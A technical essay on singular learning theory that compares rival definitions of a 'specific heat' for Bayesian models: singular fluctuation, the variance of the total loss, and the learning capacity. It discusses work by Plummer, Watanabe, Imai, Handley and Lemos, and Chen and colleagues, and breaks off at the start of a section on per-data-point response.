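If ν were a specific heat, the gap of 2ν/n between training and generalization error would also be a thermal response. The fluctuation identity holds for any energy function, which might then explain why Watanabe's equations of state hold for so many models.

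### The argument in three steps

The first step is the curvature identity that underlies the heat capacity:

(d²/dβ²) log Z(β) = Var(Σᵢ ℓᵢ)

This identity is undisputed, but it requires the second derivative of log Z = −βF with respect to β. The second derivative of the free energy F is different. Because F contains the term (λ/β) log n, its second derivative contains 2λ log n/β³, which grows without limit as the sample size n grows.

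The second step defines singular fluctuation for a single finite data set:

νₙ(β) = (β/2) Σᵢ Var(ℓᵢ)

This is βV/2, Watanabe's quantity before the average over data sets and the large-sample limit. Nothing in this step is controversial either.

Plummer joins the two in Corollary 3.2, which equates the sum of the pointwise variances with the variance of the total. With the factor β/2 from the definition of νₙ, the claim is

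(β/2) Σᵢ Var(ℓᵢ) = (β/2) Var(Σᵢ ℓᵢ) = (β/2) (d²/dβ²) log Z(β)

The paper writes the factor in front of the variance sometimes as β/2 and sometimes as β²/2, which are equal at β = 1. The second equality is the curvature identity again. The claim that ν is the specific heat depends on the first equality, which is new. Its one-line proof leaves out the covariances between different data points.

The equality holds only if those covariances add up to zero, which the independence of the data does not guarantee. Independence makes the log likelihood of the data set a sum over data points for a fixed w, but under the posterior the data are fixed and w varies. All the ℓᵢ depend on the same w, so they usually vary together.

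The equality does hold in a model that gives each data point its own parameter, with independent priors, because the ℓᵢ are then independent under the posterior. But in such a model, one data point provides no information about another. In any other model, dropping the covariances leaves out the effect of each data point on the fit to the others.

The corollary also gives the wrong factor for regular, realizable models, the case that seems to support it best. It implies that the heat capacity β² Var(H) equals β²V, or 2βνₙ, which is 2νₙ at β = 1. In large samples, the heat capacity of these models is ν, because the covariances that the corollary omits cancel half of V. A numerical comparison for misspecified and singular models also has to include the covariances.

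Watanabe treated the two variances separately in 2010. He used V in WAIC, and he used the second derivative of −log Z to study the deviance information criterion, which he found to differ from WAIC.

Plummer also gives an incorrect estimator of ν, half the posterior variance of the average log likelihood (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ. In the normal model with unknown mean and a flat prior, Var(H) is ½ at β = 1, so this estimator equals 1/(4n²) and goes to zero, while ν is ½. Elsewhere the paper correctly uses the sum of the pointwise posterior variances. In its experiments, WAIC's complexity term closely matches 2ν, but at β = 1 both are that sum by definition, so the match is not evidence for the corollary.

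### A curvature in n weights

A true statement lies close to Corollary 3.2. Give each data point i its own weight βᵢ in the posterior, and treat log Z as a function of all n weights. Differentiating twice gives

∂² log Z / ∂βᵢ ∂βⱼ = Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The curvature with respect to a single data point's weight is the variance of that point's log likelihood. Adding up these n curvatures gives V. Changing the temperature moves all the weights together, and the curvature in that direction is the sum of all the entries in the matrix, which is Var(H).

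ν comes from the curvature of the free energy with respect to separate data weights, not temperature. Much of Plummer's account still holds. V is still a response coefficient, and parameter changes that leave every prediction the same still contribute nothing to it. Using separate weights also fits the derivation of the gap between training and generalization error, which varies the weight of a single point. But the name "specific heat" doesn't fit, because specific heat is a response to temperature.

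### The wider framework of responses

Plummer's second paper, from March 2026, places ν in a larger family of quantities. Its starting point is the general covariance identity

d⟨f⟩/dβ = Cov(f, Σᵢ ℓᵢ)

As β rises, the average of f therefore rises if parameters with large f tend to fit the data well, and falls if they tend to fit badly.

In a singular model, many functions of w describe only the choice of parameters, not the distribution they produce. Plummer therefore focuses on functions that take the same value whenever two parameters give the same predictions. In a mixture of two normal distributions with equal weights and means μ and −μ, changing the sign of μ only swaps the labels of the components, so |μ| qualifies but μ does not. In reduced-rank regression, the singular values of the fitted matrix qualify, but the entries of its two factors do not. For functions that qualify, the averages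 and their rates of change depend only on the posterior over distributions.

Plummer calls the average of such a function an order parameter, the physicists' term for a quantity that tracks the structure of a system, such as the magnetization of a magnet. The order parameter's susceptibility is βVar(f), which in physics is the response of ⟨f⟩ to a small field h that changes the energy from H to H − hf. The response of ⟨f⟩ to temperature depends instead on the covariance of f with the log likelihood.

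A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits how quickly an order parameter can change:

|d⟨f⟩/dβ| ≤ √(Var(f) Var(H))

Plummer calls this the response-speed bound. A rapid change in structure requires large fluctuations in f, the total energy, or both. This supports using peaks in these variances to look for reorganization of the posterior, as Plummer does in experiments on mixtures, reduced-rank regression and a small neural network.

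Large fluctuations allow a rapid response to temperature, but the bound does not imply that one occurs. In the normal model with a flat prior, the posterior mean of θ equals the sample mean at every β, so its rate of change is zero even though both variances on the right-hand side of the bound are positive.

The framework brings together quantities that statisticians and physicists introduced for different purposes:

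| Quantity | Formula or definition | Plummer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | ⟨f⟩ | Effective structure of the model |
| Susceptibility | β Var(f) | Sensitivity of that structure |
| Heat capacity | Var(Σᵢ ℓᵢ) | Competition between explanations of the data |
| WAIC complexity | Σᵢ Var(ℓᵢ) | Variability of predictions |
| Learning coefficient λ | Coefficient of log n in the free energy | Slope of the free energy |
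| Singular fluctuation ν | Correction to predictive risk | Curvature of the free energy |
| WBIC | ⟨H⟩ at β = 1/log n | Probe at a special temperature |

The framework's most useful application is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which estimates the free energy at β = 1 from the average energy at one other temperature. Computing this free energy directly normally takes a lot of computation. The average energy contains the term λ/β, which at β = 1/log n equals λ log n, the same term that appears in the free energy at β = 1.

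Plummer's heat capacity omits the factor β² that appears in the usual C. For a quadratic energy, Plummer's version falls steadily as β rises while C stays constant, so the two curves can have different shapes and peaks. The slope that λ measures is with respect to log n, while the curvature that Plummer assigns to ν is with respect to β.

The table gives separate formulas for heat capacity and WAIC complexity, which would be equal under Corollary 3.2. Plummer still calls ν the curvature of the free energy, but more cautiously describes it as the leading contribution of log-likelihood fluctuations to that curvature in large samples. That interpretation associates ν with the heat capacity, whereas Watanabe's definition associates it with the WAIC complexity. Plummer connects the two quantities because both arise from the same fluctuation structure. They come from the same covariance matrix,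 but are different sums over it.

In the first paper, Plummer warns against reading the physical analogies literally. The second presents its experiments as illustrations and does not offer a complete theory of the response functions. Neither caveat concerns the missing covariances.

By mid-May 2026 the first paper had reached a third version under the same title. *Bayesian learning paper links singular fluctuation to specific heat*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, still describes ν as analogous to specific heat and as the curvature of the free energy, and does not mention the corollary. Neither of Plummer's papers appears to have received a published reply.

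In Shirodkar's one-dimensional results, ν depends on how flat the loss is, which suggests that ν has a geometric meaning that doesn't depend on the curvature of the free energy. For λ, Shirodkar shows how to recover the degree of flatness from the way the model's sensitivity to its parameters fades as they approach a best fit, without first finding the special coordinates that Hironaka's theorem provides. Shirodkar lists finding an equivalent method for ν as an open problem.

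## The case that the specific heat is the variance of the total loss

The rival view starts from a definition that both sides accept, that the heat capacity of a body in equilibrium is β² times the variance of its energy. Plummer gives this formula before assigning the name to ν. Once people agree on what counts as the energy of a Bayesian model, the formula determines its heat capacity.

Watanabe (2024) and Plummer both take the energy to be H, so the heat capacity is C = β²Var(H), whatever the value of the functional variance V.

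The correct name matters because C is useful. It is often close to the learning coefficient λ in large samples, and at a suitable temperature it converges to λ. Statisticians and cosmologists also use it to count the parameters that their data determine, in some cases without mentioning heat.

### From the Gibbs training error to the heat capacity

The mean energy ⟨H⟩ is n times the Gibbs training loss. Let H₀ be the energy at a best parameter, the one with the lowest expected loss on new data. H₀ does not depend on β. Watanabe's limit for the Gibbs training error then gives, for large n,

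E[⟨H⟩ − H₀] → λ/β − ν(β)

The heat capacity is −β² times the derivative of ⟨H⟩ with respect to β, so its average over data sets has the limit

E[C] → −β² (−λ/β² − ν′(β)) = λ + β²ν′(β)

where ν′ is the derivative of ν. This step assumes that the slope of the remainder also goes to zero as n grows. Watanabe differentiates the same limit in his 2010 paper on cross-validation.

Singular fluctuation ν therefore affects the heat capacity C only through the rate at which it changes with temperature. A large ν means a large gap between training and generalization error, but it need not affect C. In a regular model ν does not depend on temperature, so C tends to λ = d/2, even when the model is misspecified and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹) is far from d/2.

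The limit λ/β − ν(β) can be negative because it is measured from H₀, the energy of the parameter that is best for new data, and some other parameter usually fits the training data better. In a regular model, the lowest energy on the training data is on average ν below H₀. Measured from that lowest energy, the mean is λ/β, or d/(2β), as equipartition requires. Changing the reference level only adds a constant to the energy, so it does not affect the derivative.

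In a singular model, the value of C at one temperature does not separate λ from ν′. Values over a range of temperatures provide more information. Rearranging the limit and integrating gives

ν(β₂) − ν(β₁) = ∫ (C(β) − λ)/β² dβ, from β₁ to β₂

where C(β) is the limiting average. Someone who knew λ and the whole heat-capacity curve could therefore work out how ν changes with temperature, but not its overall level, which the gap between training and generalization error depends on. The limit also restricts ν. Since a variance cannot be negative, ν′(β) is never below −λ/β².

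### Why the result is close to λ

Equipartition extends to singular models, and the extension explains the λ term. In Watanabe's limit, the energy is t − √t ξ, where t is n times the excess loss on new data and ξ represents the randomness of the sample. If we set ξ to zero, the posterior weight is proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−βt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/β and variance λ/β², so C = λ at every temperature.

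For a single parameter w with excess loss w^(2k), the heat capacity without noise is 1/(2k). A quadratic direction contributes ½, as in the standard benchmark, a quartic direction contributes ¼, and a direction in which the loss is constant contributes nothing. The noise ξ changes these values by β²ν′(β) on average.

The result also suggests using the number of parameters d in place of mass when converting the heat capacity C to a specific heat. Dividing by the number of data points n would give zero in the limit, because C stays bounded as n grows. Dividing by d gives ½ in a regular model and about λ/d in a singular model when the noise term is small. The ratio λ/d is less than ½ if the prior is positive at the singularities.

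Watanabe needed the variance of the total loss in 2010 to study a version of the deviance information criterion, or DIC. This version adds 2Var(H)/n to the Bayes training loss at β = 1. He found that its average is

L₀ + (3λ − 2ν(1) + 2ν′(1))/n

up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The training loss contributes λ − 2ν(1) to the bracket, and the penalty contributes 2λ + 2ν′(1), which is twice the limit of E[C] at β = 1. WAIC instead has a penalty of V/n, which averages 2ν(1)/n. To this order, the two criteria have the same average only if λ + ν′(1) = ν(1), in other words if both candidates for the specific heat have the same value. Since WAIC is correct on average under Watanabe's conditions, this version of the DIC is correct only in that case.

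The heat capacity C at β = 1 can be far from λ. For the small neural network in the same paper, Watanabe estimated ν′(1) at about 3.6 and λ at about 5.6, which puts C near 9.2. Calling C an estimate of λ in such a model would be misleading unless the temperature were higher.

### A warmer posterior

Raising the temperature makes the noise less important. With s = βt, the limiting posterior weight becomes

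s^(λ−1) exp(−s + √β √s ξ)

The noise now has a factor of √β, so it shrinks as β falls, and the distribution of s approaches the gamma distribution that gives C = λ. But if β falls too far for a fixed number of data points, the posterior spreads out towards the prior, beyond the region where λ describes the shape of the loss, and C goes to zero.

A temperature that rises slowly with n avoids both problems. At β = 1/log n, the excess loss of a typical parameter is about λ log n/n per data point. This goes to zero as n grows, so the posterior still concentrates near the best parameters. β also goes to zero, and so does the noise. For 1,000 data points, β is about 0.145 and the typical excess loss is about 0.007λ per data point.

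Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, turned this into an estimator. It starts from an expansion that Watanabe proved in 2013 for β of order 1/log n:

⟨H⟩ = H₀ + λ/β − Gₙ/√β + smaller terms

Here Gₙ is a random number that depends on the data set, with mean zero and an approximately normal distribution. Differentiating and multiplying by −β² gives

β²Var(H) = λ − ½√β Gₙ + smaller terms

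To use the estimator, one samples parameters from the tempered posterior at β = 1/log n, computes the log likelihood of the whole data set at each, and divides the variance of these values by (log n)². This takes a single sampling run and does not require resolving singularities or knowing the best parameter.

Convergence is slow because the random error shrinks like 1/√(log n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 50 to 6.25 million. Averaging over independent data sets reduces the error much more efficiently, since the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Researchers can do this when they simulate the data themselves, which is how Imai uses the method.

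Other temperatures that rise slowly enough would also give λ in the limit. Imai chooses the inverse temperature 1/log n because the mean energy there matches the free energy at β = 1 to leading order, which is the property WBIC relies on. Imai argues that this choice also removes the bias from the variance estimator. The argument is weak because the estimator measures the slope of the mean energy, and matching the mean energy at one temperature does not determine its slope there.

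### Imai's simulations

Imai first tested the estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. The two means and the mixing weight were unknown, but the data came from a single standard normal distribution. The exact learning coefficient is 0.75, half the 1.5 for a regular model with three parameters. Imai ran 1,000 simulations at each sample size and sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose distant moves.

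The comparison included an older estimator by Watanabe, which uses the difference in mean energy between two temperatures. The two estimators correspond to the two ways of measuring a body's heat capacity. These are the averages, with standard deviations across simulations in brackets:

| Estimate | Sampling runs | n = 50 | n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β²Var(H) at β = 1/log n | 1 | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
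| Var(H) at β = 1 | 1 | 0.866 (0.205) | 0.786 (0.272) |
| Mean energies at 1/log n and 2/log n | 2 | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Mean energies at 1/log n and 1.1/log n | 2 | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| β²Var(H) at β = 1/log n, averaged over 100 data sets | 100 | 0.835 (0.013) | 0.763 (0.013) |

Imai's estimator was biased upward by 11% at n = 50 and 2% at n = 1000. The variance at β = 1 was on average 15% too high at n = 50 and 5% too high at n = 1000, and it varied more between data sets than Imai's estimator did. The two-temperature method was very noisy when the temperatures were close together, because it divides the sampling error in the mean energies by a small temperature difference.

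Averaging over 100 data sets reduced the spread by a factor of ten but left the bias unchanged. For a single data set, the formula for the random error predicts that the standard deviation will fall by about a quarter between n = 50 and n = 1000. It did not fall, which suggests that these samples are too small for the formula to be accurate.

Imai suggests that the larger error at β = 1 reflects ν′(1), since the average there tends to λ + ν′(1). At n = 1000, the estimator was too high by 0.036 at β = 1 and by 0.014 at β = 1/log n. Some of the excess at β = 1 is therefore probably a small-sample effect, and the simulations do not give a reliable value for ν′(1). They do show that C can be close to λ at β = 1 in a singular model, although it was not in Watanabe's neural network.

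Reduced-rank regression allows a test with larger coefficients, because its exact λ is available for every combination of model rank and true rank. Imai averaged the estimator over 100 simulated data sets for each of 15 combinations. The text gives the size of each data set as 10,000 points, while the heading of the results table gives 2,000. Three of the results were:

| Model rank | True rank | Exact λ | Estimate |
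|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 14.65 |

When the model had the true rank, four of the five estimates were within 0.2% of the exact value. When its rank was higher than necessary, all ten estimates were too low, by between 0.8% and 2.3%, so the error is unlikely to be chance. The multiplicity m can cause such a shortfall. When m is greater than 1, the log log n term in the free energy lowers C by about (m − 1)/log n, and the estimator doesn't correct for it. Imai leaves estimating m to future work.

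Imai also tried mixtures of binomial distributions, for which only upper bounds on λ were available. For a three-component model and data from one component, the estimate of λ was 1.29. One published bound is 1.5 and a tighter one is 1. Half the number of parameters is 2.5. If the tighter bound applies to Imai's prior, the estimate is at least 29% too high.

The estimates were accurate enough for choosing between models. The singular Bayesian information criterion, sBIC, approximates the free energy but requires λ for each candidate model. In simulated reduced-rank regressions with 10 to 50 data points, Imai's version with estimated values of λ performed about as well as the version with exact values, and both outperformed WBIC.

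### Counting parameters with the total variance

Twice the total variance at β = 1 is p_V, which statisticians use as an effective number of parameters. In large samples, p_V tends to d in a regular model and averages 2λ + 2ν′(1) in a singular one. The more familiar count in the DIC, p_D, is twice the difference between the log likelihood at the posterior mean and the average log likelihood over the posterior.

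Gelman and colleagues note that p_D can be negative when the posterior mean is far from the parameter that fits best. This is a serious problem in a singular model, whose best parameters may form a curve or a cross. The average of points on a curve need not be on the curve, so the posterior mean can fit much worse than any of the parameters averaged. p_D also depends on the coordinates used to describe the model. p_V has neither problem, because it is the variance of a quantity that does not depend on the coordinates.

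Cosmologists use a quantity called the Bayesian model dimensionality, which Handley and Lemos (2019) define in *Quantifying dimensionality* as twice the posterior variance of the Shannon information. The Shannon information is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior density to prior density. It equals the log likelihood minus the constant log Z(1), so its variance is Var(H) and the dimensionality is 2C at β = 1.

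Handley and Lemos also make the connection to physics explicit by using the fluctuation identity and describing the dimensionality as proportional to a heat capacity. This thermal interpretation first drew their attention to the quantity. They point out that a heat capacity grows with the number of active degrees of freedom, which in a statistical model are the directions that the data constrain.

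They tested it on four sets of observations, fitting the standard cosmological model with six parameters. Two of the analyses added many nuisance parameters, which describe the instruments and other complications. The table compares the dimensionality with p_D:

| Observations | Parameters sampled | Dimensionality | p_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SH₀ES (local expansion rate) | 6 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | −40.12 ± 0.02 |
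| BOSS (galaxy clustering) | 6 | 2.95 ± 0.07 | −9.55 ± 0.05 |
| Dark Energy Survey | 26 | 14.03 ± 0.30 | 10.79 ± 0.14 |
| Planck (cosmic microwave background) | 21 | 15.84 ± 0.38 | 14.91 ± 0.16 |

The first two rows can be checked against known counts of constrained parameters. The SH₀ES data measure only the present expansion rate of the universe, so the correct count is one. BOSS constrains three combinations of parameters, so the correct count is three. The dimensionality is close to the correct count in each row, while p_D is negative. In the SH₀ES analysis, the data leave most of the six parameters free, and the expansion rate at their posterior mean depends almost entirely on the prior.

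The dimensionality can also measure how many parameters two data sets both constrain. Handley and Lemos add the dimensionalities of the separate analyses and subtract that of the joint analysis. For the Dark Energy Survey and Planck, the result is 3.98 ± 0.77, consistent with the four cosmological parameters Handley and Lemos expected the survey to constrain. A variant of p_D that uses the maximum-likelihood parameter instead of the posterior mean gives 7.46, although the two analyses share only six parameters.

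Gelman and colleagues consider p_D more numerically stable than p_V, but Handley and Lemos found the opposite for their data. The two assessments concern different conditions. When the posterior is close to normal, a mean is easier to estimate than a variance from a limited number of draws. In Handley and Lemos's cosmological analyses, the choice of point estimate caused larger errors than the sampling did.

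However, the dimensionality does not always equal the number of parameters. For one-parameter posteriors with a flat prior, Handley and Lemos calculate 1 for the normal distribution, 0 for the uniform, 2 for the sharply peaked Laplace, and about 6.6 for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy. They regard the uniform and Cauchy cases as pathological. Restricting the prior's range lowers the Cauchy value.

Most of these values make sense for a heat capacity. If the likelihood is proportional to exp(−|x|^p), then C = 1/p at every temperature and the dimensionality is 2/p. The dimensionality is therefore 2 for the Laplace distribution (p = 1), 1 for the normal (p = 2), and approaches 0 as p grows and the distribution becomes uniform. When p is an even number 2k, C is 1/(2k), the learning coefficient for an excess loss of w^(2k). The dimensionality therefore measures how quickly the fit worsens away from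 its best value, and equals the number of parameters only when the loss is quadratic.

*Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (2024) counts the unconstrained parameters in many models of the early universe by subtracting the dimensionality from the number of parameters. This count can be negative when the posterior is sharper than a normal distribution. The dimensionality tended to be higher for the models that the data most disfavoured, because data can tightly constrain a model's parameters even when the model fits badly. Cosmologists still use the dimensionality, for example in *unimpeded* (2025), a public collection of posterior samples for comparing cosmological models and data sets.

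### Spacing the temperatures of a sampler

The total variance also has a practical use because it is a heat capacity. A sampler at β = 1 can get stuck near one good set of parameters and miss others. Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, proposed running many copies of a system at different temperatures and letting them swap states. The hot copies move freely, and the swaps help the cold copies escape local minima.

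Suppose two copies have inverse temperatures β₁ < β₂ and energies H₁ and H₂. The standard rule accepts a swap with probability

min(1, exp[(β₂ − β₁)(H₂ − H₁)])

The hotter copy usually has the higher energy, so the exponent is usually negative. By the fluctuation identity, the mean energies at nearby temperatures differ by about Δβ Var(H), where Δβ = β₂ − β₁. The average exponent is therefore about −C(Δβ/β)², and swaps remain frequent only if Δβ/β is no larger than about 1/√C.

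Where C is nearly constant, neighbouring inverse temperatures should therefore have a constant ratio, and covering the range from β_min to 1 takes about √C log(1/β_min) steps. Where C rises, the temperatures need to be closer together. The reduced-rank regression with six hidden units in Watanabe's 2007 experiment has 72 parameters and λ = 17. If C stays close to λ, going from β = 0.01 to β = 1 takes about 19 steps. Using d/2 = 36 in place of λ would give 28.

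*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* compares measured swap rates in Bayesian learning with an earlier theoretical formula for large samples, and proposes using that theory to check whether the sampler has converged.

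## The case that sample size plays the part of temperature

Both earlier candidates describe how a posterior behaves for a fixed set of observations. In 2017, LaMont and Wiggins proposed varying the number of observations, n, and treating 1/n as the temperature. A small sample leaves many parameters plausible, much as a hot gas can occupy many states, and a large sample confines the posterior to a small region. The resulting heat capacity, which they call the learning capacity, measures how quickly predictions improve as data arrive.

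### From the learning curve to a heat capacity

If Ĥ(w) = H(w)/n is the average loss per data point, the likelihood is exp(−nĤ(w)), so n takes the place of the inverse temperature in Boltzmann's formula. The energy U should then be minus the derivative of log Z with respect to n, but since n is a whole number, LaMont and Wiggins use a difference instead. They take log Z for n − 1 of the points, subtract log Z for all n, and average over which point is omitted.

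Each difference is the Bayes loss on the omitted point, so U is the leave-one-out cross-validation loss. The learning capacity is

C_L = −n² dU/dn

In large samples, the average Bayes loss has the form U = L₀ + λ/n. Its slope in n is −λ/n², so C_L = λ, which in a regular model is half the number of parameters. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches the derivation of this form from the free energy for neural networks, provided that predictions average over the posterior. As with the tempered heat capacity, a multiplicity m above 1 lowers C_L by about (m − 1)/log n. LaMont and Wiggins leave out this correction.

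Each parameter of a regular model adds 1/(2n) to the predictive loss. LaMont and Wiggins identify this with equipartition, which gives each quadratic direction an energy of T/2. Statisticians already knew the 1/(2n) rule from Akaike's criterion, but LaMont and Wiggins found no earlier account of its connection to equipartition.

### Where the capacity departs from half the parameter count

The learning capacity can be far from its limit in small samples. LaMont and Wiggins solve the case of a normal distribution with unknown mean in d dimensions and a normal prior. Let n₀ be the variance of the data divided by the variance of the prior, which is the number of observations the prior is worth. Then

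C_L = d / (2(1 + n₀/n)²)

When there is little data, the prior determines the parameters and the capacity is close to zero. LaMont and Wiggins compare this to a gas in a box, whose position coordinates add nothing to its heat capacity because the walls limit them.

The capacity C_L can also vanish at low temperature, which corresponds to a large sample. If the mean must be an integer, the model behaves like a continuous one when there are too few data to distinguish neighbouring integers. Once there are enough, more data bring almost no further improvement and C_L falls to zero. Similarly, the heat capacity of a quantum system falls towards zero when the system is too cold to reach its first excited state.

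LaMont and Wiggins's singular example is a mixture of two exponential lifetimes with three free parameters, which they evaluated numerically at n = 100. C_L was 1.5, half the parameter count, when the two components had equal shares, and 0.61, close to the ½ expected from a single parameter, when the second component had a share of zero. They propose calling a model "sloppy" whenever C_L is less than d/2. Earlier definitions of sloppiness used the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which depend on the choice of coordinates.

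### New data and reweighted data

Tempering with β = 2 counts every observation twice, whereas doubling the sample size adds n new observations with their own random errors. Both changes narrow the posterior, but only the new observations tend to move its centre closer to the truth.

The normal model shows how much this matters. Averaging the tempered heat capacity at β = 1 over data sets, with the true mean drawn from the prior as LaMont and Wiggins assume, gives ½(1 − n₀²/(n + n₀)²) per dimension. The two capacities approach the same limit at different speeds:

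| Sample size | Learning capacity per dimension | Tempered heat capacity per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| n = n₀ | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| n = 9n₀ | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| n → ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In singular models, C_L and the tempered heat capacity can differ even in the limit of large n. For large n and m = 1, the average of −log Z is βnL₀ + λ log n + c(β), where c(β) includes the effect of the noise in the sample. C_L tends to λ at β = 1 because differentiating with respect to n removes c(β). The tempered heat capacity comes from differentiating with respect to β, so c(β) still contributes and the limit is λ + β²ν′(β). For Watanabe's small neural network, the two limits are about 5.6 and 9.2.

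LaMont and Wiggins considered tempering and rejected it for two reasons. First, tempering gives ordinary Bayesian inference only at β = 1, whereas varying the sample size always does. Second, the tempered energy is a loss on the training data, while U measures prediction. They concede that β is more convenient because it varies continuously and helps samplers explore. Plummer's two papers use tempering without citing LaMont and Wiggins.

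### Measurements on neural networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated C_L for neural networks from test losses. They used about 15 sample sizes, from 200 to 50,000 for the image data. At each size they drew four data sets and split each into five folds. They held out each fold in turn and trained five networks on the rest, from different random starts. U(n) was the average loss of these 100 networks on their held-out folds.

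The slope is harder to estimate than the loss because the factor n² magnifies errors. With only two sample sizes, n and 2n, the estimate would be 2n(U(n) − U(2n)). At n = 25,000, independent errors of 0.01 in the two losses would produce an error of about 700 in the capacity. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that C_L follows an S-shaped curve in log n, integrated that curve, and fitted the result to the losses. A polynomial fit gave similar estimates.

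These are their results at the largest sample size, 2 million for the text data set WikiText-2 and 50,000 for the image data sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits, which the networks sorted into odd and even, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% | 0.09 |
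| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% | 0.43 |
| Simple recurrent | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% | 5.53 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% | 4.86 |

In a regular model the share would be 50%. Even allowing for the large uncertainties, the capacities are tiny compared with the number of weights, and they also depend on the task. Chen and colleagues trained the same fully connected network on artificial data with 200 inputs, labelled by another network with random weights. When they concentrated the variation of the inputs in fewer directions, the capacity fell from 1,117 to 70.

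The capacity rose with n. Different networks trained on the same data had about the same capacity at small n but diverged at larger n. Most curves levelled off at large n, but not those for AllCNN and the LSTM. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more data when the capacity is on its lower plateau, and trying another architecture when it is on the upper one, where the loss falls only as 1/n. But the fitted curve always has two plateaus, so the fit alone is weak evidence that the capacity does.

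Chen and colleagues also propose choosing the network with the smallest capacity at a given n. The evidence for this rule is mixed. The rank correlation between capacity and test loss, which would be 1 for identical orderings, averaged 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2. At the largest sample sizes, the network with the higher capacity had the lower loss on both CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2. C_L describes only the slope of the learning curve, so a network with a high capacity may still predict better if its lowest attainable loss L₀ is lower.

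The capacity did better at removing double descent, the pattern in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in fully connected networks with 10 to 100 hidden units on MNIST when they plotted test loss against the number of weights. When they plotted it against the capacity instead, the loss rose steadily at every sample size except 50,000, where the trend was not statistically significant.

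The sampling may have affected the results at large n. Chen and colleagues drew their data sets with replacement before splitting them into folds. If they kept duplicates, about 55% of the held-out images at n = 50,000 on CIFAR-10 would also have appeared in the training folds. At small n the overlap would be negligible, so the learning curve would look steeper than it really is.

### Learning rate as temperature

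The learning-capacity experiments appear to have had no direct follow-up in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses a third temperature, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives that noisy steps add a loss proportional to the learning rate, regardless of how sharply the loss curves. The heat capacity is the slope of this extra loss against the learning rate, and every quadratic direction contributes equally to it, as in equipartition.

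*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) estimates the temperature from the loss and entropy of networks during training. The temperature rises with the learning rate, but for small learning rates in overparameterized networks it falls as training continues, so a constant learning rate does not always give a constant temperature. These heat capacities describe noise in the optimizer, and neither approach involves changing the amount of data.

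### What the learning capacity reveals about ν

If C_L is the specific heat of learning, then specific heat and the singular fluctuation ν are different quantities. At β = 1, ν cancels from the Bayes generalization error, so the learning capacity of Bayes predictions does not depend on ν.

The derivation of C_L = λ does not apply to the capacities that Chen and colleagues measured, because it requires predictions averaged over the posterior. They describe their method as an effective way to calculate λ, but they averaged the losses of single networks, as the Gibbs method does. If those networks were random draws from the posterior at β = 1, their excess loss would be (λ + ν)/n and the capacity would tend to λ + ν. For Watanabe's small network, λ + ν is about 13.5, more than twice λ. If the networks were maximum-likelihood fits of a regular model, the capacity would tend to ν.

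Networks trained by gradient descent may not match either case, so the measured capacities describe a network together with its training method. Chen and colleagues found similar capacities for two common optimizers on wide residual networks. Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the training steps to sample from the posterior, gave much higher values. That comparison is hard to interpret because the Langevin version also replaced the logarithmic loss with the probability given to wrong labels.

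The difference between the Gibbs and Bayes capacities is ν, so someone with posterior samples at many sample sizes could recover ν from two learning curves. This would take much more computation than using the functional variance V, which estimates 2ν from a single posterior at β = 1.

A single posterior does contain some information about C_L. The capacity is approximately n² times the average gain in the log density of one new point x from also learning another new point y:

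log⟨p(x|w)p(y|w)⟩ − log⟨p(x|w)⟩ − log⟨p(y|w)⟩

This gain can be averaged over many held-out pairs without retraining, but the result depends heavily on the training set. In the normal model with true mean 0, variance 1 and a flat prior, the result is about nx̄² − ½, where x̄ is the sample mean. Its average over data sets is the correct value, ½, but it is negative when x̄ is close to zero. A reliable value therefore still requires many training sets.

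The main argument for the learning capacity is that it comes from held-out loss, which users usually want to reduce. Estimating it from trained networks also avoids sampling a posterior over millions of weights. LaMont and Wiggins's original definition lacks this second advantage because its U is a Bayes loss, which requires a posterior at each sample size even with Watanabe's shortcut of computing cross-validation from a single set of posterior draws.

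The held-out version also works for methods that have no posterior. Chen and colleagues applied it to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on three tabular datasets. The capacity was about 0.1% of the number of leaves, the end points of the trees. It kept rising at large n when the trees could grow freely, and levelled off when each tree could have at most 100 leaves.

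## The case that singular fluctuation measures sensitivity to single data points

Changing the temperature or the sample size affects the whole data set at once. ν can also be read as a response coefficient, like a specific heat, but one that measures the response to the weight of a single data point instead of to temperature.

### The self-response of a data point

Suppose again that each data point i has its own weight βᵢ, so that the posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(Σⱼ βⱼℓⱼ(w)). The covariance identity for the temperature carries over to a single weight, with ℓᵢ in place of the total log likelihood:

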